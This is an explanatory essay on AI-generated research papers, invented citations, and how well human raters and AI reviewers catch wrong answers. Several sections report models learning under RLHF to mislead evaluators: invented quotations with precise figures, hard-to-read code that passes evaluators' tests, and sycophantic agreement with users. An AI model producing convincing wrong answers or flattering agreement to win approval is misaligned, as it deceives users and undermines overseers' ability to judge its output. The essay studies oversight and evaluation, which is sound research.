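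The board is right that a false reference doesn't make a result false. A correct proof stays correct even if the introduction cites a survey that doesn't exist. A false reference does more damage when the argument depends on the cited finding, because the claim then has no support. Neither GPTZero nor Ansari reported which claims the 100 citations were meant to support, so it's unclear how many of the 53 papers contain arguments that depend on a false reference.

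Even a harmless invented reference might be a warning about the rest of the paper, since it shows that the authors didn't check at least one piece of a model's output. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks how much a reader can conclude from one such reference. The best evidence on this comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers.

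Even before ChatGPT, some references matched nothing in any database because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues took the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. The rate was about 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, although the moderators don't systematically check references. Invented references therefore tend to accompany other faults, but a particular paper with invented references may have no other faults.

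Most of the increase came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched, so a few papers with many unmatched references can't account for it. arXiv's moderation, which had apparently kept out SCIgen papers altogether, let through an estimated 78.8% of the invented references.

Journals did no better. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This is stronger evidence about review than the NeurIPS list, because it also counts references that someone removed before publication. The study leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so reviewers may have caught more than the 14.7% that were removed.

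Invented titles are also the easiest kind of false citation to find, because a program can look them up. Zhao and colleagues think papers more often cite a real work for something it doesn't show. Someone has to read the cited work to catch that.

### What conferences did in 2026

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 papers with invented references at six recent conferences on language processing, with a sharp rise in 2025. The organisers of ACL 2026, the leading conference in that field, then found more than 100 such papers among those they had accepted. They ran an automated check on the final versions, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Reviewers had already caught many other cases, and the organisers had rejected those submissions, so some reviewers do look up references.

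ACL withdrew its acceptance of all these papers, even though some authors might already have booked their travel. It later added that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process. ACL's response was much harsher than the NeurIPS board's response to the same fault.

ICLR also treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics and a reason for rejection. For its 2026 conference, it used detectors of AI-written text to choose which papers to examine, but it acted only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. GPTZero had found more than 50 invented citations in submissions to that conference, and Ansari notes that some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions, partly to reduce the number of "slop papers".

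The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026, which takes essays that argue for a view, tested submissions for human authorship. It rejected 178 and asked the submitters of another 123 to prove, for example with a version history, that they had developed the substance of the paper before a model rewrote it. NeurIPS (2026) explained that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers". This argument holds even if the text is correct, because the reviewer can't tell whether the authors have checked it. It is stronger for essays than for proofs or experiments, which a reader can partly judge without knowing how the author worked.

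### AI-written papers that passed review

Some AI-written papers have done well with reviewers who did read them. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. Their system, The AI Scientist, had proposed the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. People gave it the workshop's theme and picked the most promising results at each stage, but changed nothing in the papers.

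Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that one paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The successful paper described a failed idea for training neural networks, which suited a workshop on negative results. The team withdrew it after review, as planned. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers therefore never made the final assessment, when they could have rejected it.

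The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this was not a hard test. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been $1-0.3^3$, or 97%. If each had only a 30% chance, it would still have been 66%. One acceptance in three attempts shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it could do so regularly.

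This also shouldn't be counted as a false acceptance. The organisers had warned reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, so the reviewers had reason to be suspicious. The team's researchers reviewed the papers too and agreed that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. They did find mistakes in the papers, such as crediting the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced it in 1997. The same conference's track for very short papers accepted another group's partly AI-written work even though, according to Sakana AI, the reviewers on average recommended rejection.

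In 2026 a paper produced with AI passed review at a main conference. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a project on training neural networks. ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted the resulting paper as a talk. But people had thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript before submission, so the acceptance reflects their work as much as the system's. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of papers from a more autonomous system met the standard for acceptance, but an AI reviewer made those judgments, so they are not evidence of what human reviewers would accept.

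Readers who knew the subject especially well were much less impressed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and would have rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre" and the writing "dense and heavily hedged". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent concluded no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

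Two papers are too few to generalise about what AI agents can do. The detailed objections are still interesting because both reviewers had already worked on the same question and could tell that the difficulty came from the paper. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might have blamed their own ignorance instead, as Kelly-Bootle suggested readers do.

### Authorship is no longer a sign of quality

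An editor who knows that SCIgen wrote a paper can reject it without reading it. Editors can no longer do this with AI-written text in general, because AI systems have now solved major open problems in mathematics, and rejecting everything written by a machine would mean rejecting those proofs too.

Knowing whether AI wrote a paper can still help predict its quality. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions, 400 written by AI and 600 by people, and that 5% of the AI papers and 25% of the human ones deserve acceptance (the numbers are invented). Rejecting all the AI papers would spare reviewers 380 bad papers but also exclude 20 good ones. Reviewers would still have to judge the content of the other 600 to find the 450 bad ones.

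A human name on a paper has also become weaker evidence that somebody understands it. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, whose experiment with planted errors appeared above, was an editor of Transactions on Machine Learning Research. He picked ten submissions due for rejection without review and asked to talk to their authors first. *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, says that seven of these meetings took place. In three of them, the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what problem their paper addressed or what a symbol meant. Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so three in seven can't be used to estimate the rate among submissions in general. An author may also not understand a paper because a co-author or a paid ghostwriter wrote it.

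Kevin Munger (2026), a political scientist who edits a journal, says in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* that in two months he received three requests to review papers that were largely or substantially AI-generated. The journals' editors told him they would do nothing about it. Munger wants editors to stop arguing about who wrote a text and to reject badly written papers at the desk without mentioning AI. He guesses that a full review takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection.

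His proposal saves reviewers' time, but it judges the prose rather than the content, so it will work only as long as models write badly. It would also reject a sound result that is badly written and let through a wrong one that is written well. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, suggests something closer to a check of content. He finds that in many LLM-written papers, perhaps most, the paragraphs don't add up to a coherent scientific account. An editor may be able to see this in the 10 to 15 minutes that Reiter says a desk decision takes, though he warns that such quick judgments disadvantage unusual papers most, which may be the more useful ones.

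A paper can be coherent and well written but still wrong, and checking for those two qualities won't catch the error. A program can check the proofs of some mathematical results, but for most papers a reviewer still has to work out whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

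## Are people who judge AI output misled in the same way?

People who judge AI output approve many wrong answers, even after reading them and with money at stake. The hoax cases don't show why, because nobody seems to have read the paper in most of the well-documented ones.

### The argument from gibberish papers

An argument from gibberish papers to AI oversight might run as follows.

1. Editors and conference committees have accepted papers that mean nothing.
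2. They accepted them because the papers had the surface features of real research.
3. People who judge AI output often can't check its content, so they will rely on surface features too.
4. Developers train models on these people's approval, so the models will learn to produce those features whether or not the content is right.
5. People will therefore approve more and more AI output that is wrong.

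The hoax papers show that gatekeepers have accepted nonsense, but not that they accepted it because of how it looked. Even in the medical trials with planted errors, trust in the author and the difficulty of checking explained more than impressive prose did. The claim that people approve work because of its surface features therefore needs other evidence, ideally from experiments in which people judge AI output directly.

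The comparison also breaks down in several places, and the differences don't all point the same way.

| Hoax papers | AI output | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tuned SCIgen to please reviewers | RLHF rewards whatever raters approve | AI errors may be harder to spot |
| Many gatekeepers never read the paper | Developers pay raters to read | Raters should do better |
| Hoaxers often chose careless venues | Developers choose their raters and can test them on questions with known answers | Raters should do better |
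| A competent reader can recognise gibberish | An answer may be wrong in one detail, in a field the rater doesn't know | Raters should do worse |
| Every hoax paper was worthless | Most answers from a good model are right | Fewer bad outputs, but trusting the model usually pays off, so raters may stop looking for errors |

The effect of training is the hardest to predict. Raters who know something about a subject approve right answers more often than wrong ones, so training on their approval can make a model more accurate as well as more persuasive.

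Paying people to read seems to rule out the crudest failures. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed paid raters two answers, one of which was written for a different prompt. The raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. People this attentive would presumably notice that a SCIgen paper doesn't answer their question.

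Raters can read an answer without forming much of an opinion about it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 paid participants choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen a reasonable answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

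This doesn't prove that the original choices were careless. The page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed and said nothing. But participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their choices were probably close to arbitrary.

### What a higher false acceptance rate would do

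An invented example shows why a change in false acceptance matters. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepts 44% of them, while the model's accuracy stays the same.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
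| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 13.2 of 30 |
| All answers accepted | 69 | 76.2 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 17.3% |

Someone who relies on the judge's approval now gets a wrong answer about one time in six, up from one in twelve. The approval rate has also risen, from 69% to about 76%, so a developer who tracks only approval would conclude that the model had improved.

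A more accurate model could make up for this. When the judge accepts 44% of wrong answers, the model would need to get about 84% of its answers right, up from 70%, to bring the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones back to 8.7%. So the harm done by training doesn't depend only on the false acceptance rate.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

The 24-point increase in the example comes from an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and tested whether people became worse at judging the output.

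In one task, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

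In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the program.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading questions. They trained a task-specific one on human judgments of arguments about such questions, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, they based the reward on whether the program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

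| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, false acceptance rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

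The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

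Training also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, one answer about open-access publishing contained made-up quotations with precise economic figures, and an evaluator cited the figures as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

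This is closer to the argument's prediction than anything in the SCIgen record. People looked at the output, tried to judge it, and approved more wrong answers after a program had optimised for approval.

### The replication critique

Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is much less certain. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found problems that made it almost impossible for the reading model to learn to be right.

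During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story.

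A model in this position can gain reward only by arguing better for what is often a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, each of their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the problems in one setting, the reading questions scored by the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, so they had to replace Llama 2, the small Meta model in the original experiment, with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50% even as reward increased.

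In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall as reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the older model or its instructions must have contributed. The researchers did not test these two causes separately, partly because each run used eight large processors for about three days.

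They didn't retrain the programming model. Its training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programming.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. They argued that real judges with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still called the effect unintended because they hadn't told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

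The reply is a reasonable defence of a deliberately imperfect experiment, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing stories. A rater with three minutes can also look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model could not. The result seems to show what happens when the reward carries almost no information about correctness. Some real tasks, such as judging a research plan in an unfamiliar field, may come close to that, but many don't.

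Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how often people accept the corrected model's wrong answers. Its remaining mistakes might still be more convincing than before. Suppose evaluators accept 90% of right answers, and their acceptance of wrong ones rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. If accuracy also rises from 49% to 72%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 35% to 23%. Users would be better off overall, even though evaluators would catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

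Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of its responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The comparison did not measure how often anyone believed such language.

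### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The evaluators' mistakes in the reading task might simply reflect the three-minute time limit. Recchia and colleagues gave people much longer. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and, over several weeks, asked each of them 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language.

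For each question, participants went through the following steps.

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
3. They revised their estimate.
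4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

Over 48 questions, that adds up to about 16 hours of research per person.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the extra guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups would have scored slightly higher by always copying GPT-4's answer, so on average they rejected its right answers more often than they caught its wrong ones.

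Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so they did pick up some sign of the errors, but not enough to make them less confident. Several explained that they had found nothing against the AI's answer. One concluded that a wrong answer must be correct after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

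Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence for people who don't know where to look, and GPT-4's suggestions did not help them much. Experts reviewed its suggestions for the twelve questions it had answered wrongly and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Unlike the acceptance of SCIgen papers, these results can't be blamed on skipped reading, but there is also little sign that fluent or technical writing fooled the participants. One wrote that "more often than not, AI is correct", which was true of the answers in the study. When participants couldn't tell whether an answer was right, they trusted a source with a good record, much as some of the BMJ's reviewers trusted a paper once they learned that it had come from a published article. This works well on most questions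 but fails when the reviewer needs to catch an error.

### Answer if you know, copy if you don't

An influential 2022 experiment had seemed much more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the model, had helped.

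Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, participants averaged 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. This suggests that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model.

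Such a strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error in an unfamiliar field. Suppose that each question has four options, that a person knows 40% of the answers, and that the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. A person who guesses on the rest scores $0.4+0.6\times0.25$, or 55%. A person who copies the model on the rest scores

$$0.4+0.6\times0.7=82\%$$

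The person accepts every wrong answer to a question they can't answer, even though this looks like successful oversight. If the questions get harder and the person knows only 5% of the answers, the combined score drops to 71.5%, barely above the model's own 70%. The benefit almost disappears when the overseer knows much less than the system, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

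The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The number of messages might therefore be a poor measure of strategy. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy on the other task, which used questions about long stories. They point out that participants had only five minutes and could not read the whole story, so few would have known the answer on their own. The improvement on that task therefore needs a different explanation.

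In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed hard questions with GPT-3.5, an older model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

### Limits of the null result

Recchia and colleagues emphasise that their results apply to simple forms of help and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested only questions with two options and didn't try debate over several rounds. They also expect that experts, or people whose material is easier to check, might show less confirmation bias.

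The main study could reliably detect an improvement of about four questions out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the guidance, though the guided group scored slightly lower. Among the first 67 participants, the guided group did significantly worse, but this difference did not appear among the remaining 39. The guidance may have distracted some people or led them to follow its suggestions mechanically.

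The study sets a useful standard for other oversight methods. A method improves accuracy only if people using it are right more often than they would be by copying the model's answer. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method had met this standard against a frontier model that was free to argue for the answer it judged correct.

### Do raters reward confident and well-formatted answers?

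The evidence so far doesn't establish that surface features mislead raters, because people might approve wrong answers for other reasons. Hosking and colleagues tested one such feature, a confident tone, by telling models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Paid raters marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples. The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive.

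The result is close to the evidence that would support the argument from gibberish papers, although the comparison depends on the researchers' own annotations. Separate raters scored the answers' overall quality, and their scores correlated strongly with how assertive the answers sounded (0.68), but that could partly be because good answers tend to sound confident.

Complex, technical language had a different effect. Raters did not report fewer factual errors in answers that used it, although the researchers counted fewer. In this case, a surface feature was some evidence of quality.

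Newer studies use votes from public websites, where people compare answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called. An AI judge scored each response for accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. For an average user choosing between two otherwise identical responses, they estimated the following:

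| Comparison | First response wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 7 against accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 against accuracy 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer against average length | 60% |

By these estimates, a response that scores 7 but is one standard deviation longer than a perfect one would beat it slightly more than half the time. A model trained on such votes would learn to avoid gross errors but would gain about as much from writing more as from fixing the last small mistakes.

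The figures probably understate how much users care about accuracy, because mistakes by the AI judge would weaken the measured link. Users may also notice small errors and not mind them, which is different from being fooled. But the pattern is consistent with the view that people find it easier to recognise a bad answer than to tell a good one from a perfect one.

Formatting has a smaller effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After allowing for other features, it found that answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, these differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively. Adjusting the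 site's ranking for style did not clearly bring it closer to independent tests of ability, so style may carry some information about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues don't treat the association as proof of bias.

People don't seem to know how much such features matter to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used an earlier dataset in which 1,396 people first said what they valued in AI responses and then rated 29,347 of them. On average, they rated the importance of factual, informative responses at 89 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey had not asked about, predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities people said they valued. Those text measures are crude, because counting words and phrases can't establish whether a response is factual. A different measure showed that stated priorities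 did matter, since people who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had considered strong on it.

Some of a reward model's preference for long answers may not come from raters. Wu trained reward models on human choices after randomly swapping some of the labels. With half of the labels swapped, the data no longer contained any information about what people preferred, but the reward model's scores still tended to rise with length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

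### Do they reward agreement?

Raters might also reward agreement with the user, regardless of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed human choices that Anthropic had collected for training. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

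Experiments with users give similar results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a flattering model's responses about 9% higher than those of a less agreeable one, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose which one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. At least some of them seem to have preferred talking to it without overestimating its advice.

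Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy more directly in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave the same model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The model ended up right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% without special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user almost no matter what. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions, they found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

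Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so they never had to choose between a true answer and a pleasant one. The instructions also didn't separate tone from disagreement, and the accurate version may have sounded colder. The most sycophantic version got no better ratings than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users often, so more agreement may not bring more approval beyond a certain point.

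Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies users' claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested. An AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92% of test items, measured how far each response agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

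| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, so rewarding agreement in those cases is not a mistake. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying, because a model trained on those votes would learn to side with users who are in the wrong, for instance in a quarrel.

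Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences come partly from how each project collected its judgments. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts and may pick the one they like. Anthropic asked paid workers to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values, which may have made them think harder about what makes a good answer. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't show that the instructions caused the difference. If they did, developers could reduce the reward for misplaced agreement by changing whom they ask and what they ask them to judge, without finding more knowledgeable raters.

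## How many planted errors do AI reviewers catch?

People who judge AI output often accept wrong answers, so an obvious remedy is to add an AI reviewer, a language model that assesses a paper or another model's output. In tests on scientific papers, the best AI reviewers caught roughly 60% to 80% of planted errors, while many older or smaller models caught less than 30%. These figures measure recall. There is much less evidence about precision, the share of a reviewer's complaints that are right.

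### What counts as a catch

The method is the same as in the medical trials, except that a language model writes the review. A planted error counts as caught only if the review identifies it. A second language model usually checks this, because there are too many reviews for people to read.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. His first errors were so basic that the models found them easily, so he made the test harder by also deleting text, which requires a reviewer to notice that something is missing. In one paper he deleted a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires, and in another he deleted the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

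Other studies plant different errors and use different rules for counting a catch. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires a comment to quote the altered passage and explain what is wrong with it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) has a similar rule, and the evidence against each false statement remains elsewhere in the paper under review. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) only requires a model to point to the right passage. In *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), the review must list the error among the paper's weaknesses. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) counts a catch if any of four generated reviews of a paper finds the error.

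In a sample of 253 verdicts from Xi and colleagues' test, the AI judges agreed with human annotators on 246. The planted errors are less reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs, 33 were real errors, two were not and five were ambiguous. If that sample is typical, even a perfect reviewer would score between 83% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous cases count as real errors.

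### Eight tests compared

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the system that reviewed every paper in the main review phase of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) graded the planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and also had each system review unaltered copies of the same papers.

| Study | Model | Field | Planted errors | Task | Share caught |
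|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Nov 2025 | GPT-5, best of five | Machine learning | 713 that undermine a key claim | Find errors, at most ten passages | 39.1% |
| Biswas and colleagues, Apr 2026 | Unnamed frontier model | AI | 783, from poor presentation to incorrect methods | One review prompt / review in stages | 42.9% / 63.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, best of six | Eight subjects, from genomics to econometrics | Altered formulas, false claims, bad reasoning, flawed experiments | List all issues / check passage by passage | 59.8% / 71.6% |
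| Teo and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AI | 1,164 contradictions | General review, four attempts | Over 70% in main claims, fewer in minor points |
| Litvak, Nov 2026 | 11 systems and settings, GPT-5.5 best | Psychology | 100, including deletions | Review | 30% to 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, Nov 2026 | GPT-5.5, best single model | Astrophysics; machine learning | 357 in mathematics, numbers, citations and general content | One-sentence prompt / long checking prompt | 60.5% / 61.3%; 63.9% / 81.1% |
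| Alharbi, 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | Machine learning | 145 contradictions and invalid claims | General review / told to cross-check | 12.1% / 22.2% |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | ProReviewer, a small trained model | AI | 115 logical errors | General review | 27% |

The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak ran in June 2026. More capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have come out since. The best guide to how current models would do is therefore GPT-5.5's result, which was between 60% and 81% of the planted errors caught, depending on the papers and the instructions.

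Alharbi tested two much older models, one of which, Pixtral-Large, dates from November 2024. He concludes that "current LLMs" are not suitable for scoring or screening papers, but results from those two models can't establish that for the models of late 2026.

### The model and its instructions

The choice of model accounts for much of the variation. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three frontier models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, and the results differed by about 50 percentage points. They also tried a 978-line prompt that told the models what to check and how:

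| | Astrophysics: short prompt → long prompt | Machine learning: short prompt → long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 73.3% |

The long prompt helped the weaker models most, presumably because GPT-5.5 already did much of this checking without being told to. Length itself doesn't seem to matter. With a concise version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine learning errors. In an even shorter instruction, Alharbi asked the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures themselves. This nearly doubled the catch rate, but the models still missed 78% of the errors.

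Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and download papers. With the short prompt, it only read the astrophysics papers and replied, and it caught fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, which told it to check things, it wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts to test calculations and caught 91% of the numerical errors in those papers.

Training a model to write reviews doesn't necessarily help either. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught less than 2% of the errors in both fields, including its own field of machine learning. It had learned to write text that looks like a review, which evidently doesn't require finding the errors. Its small size may be part of the reason, but ProReviewer is equally small and did much better on a different test. Fang and colleagues trained ProReviewer to log each of a paper's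 claims as it reads and mark it as supported, weak or invalid. It caught 27% of the logical errors, while three other reviewing systems built on a model about 50 times as large caught 15% to 21%.

### Hard errors and easy ones

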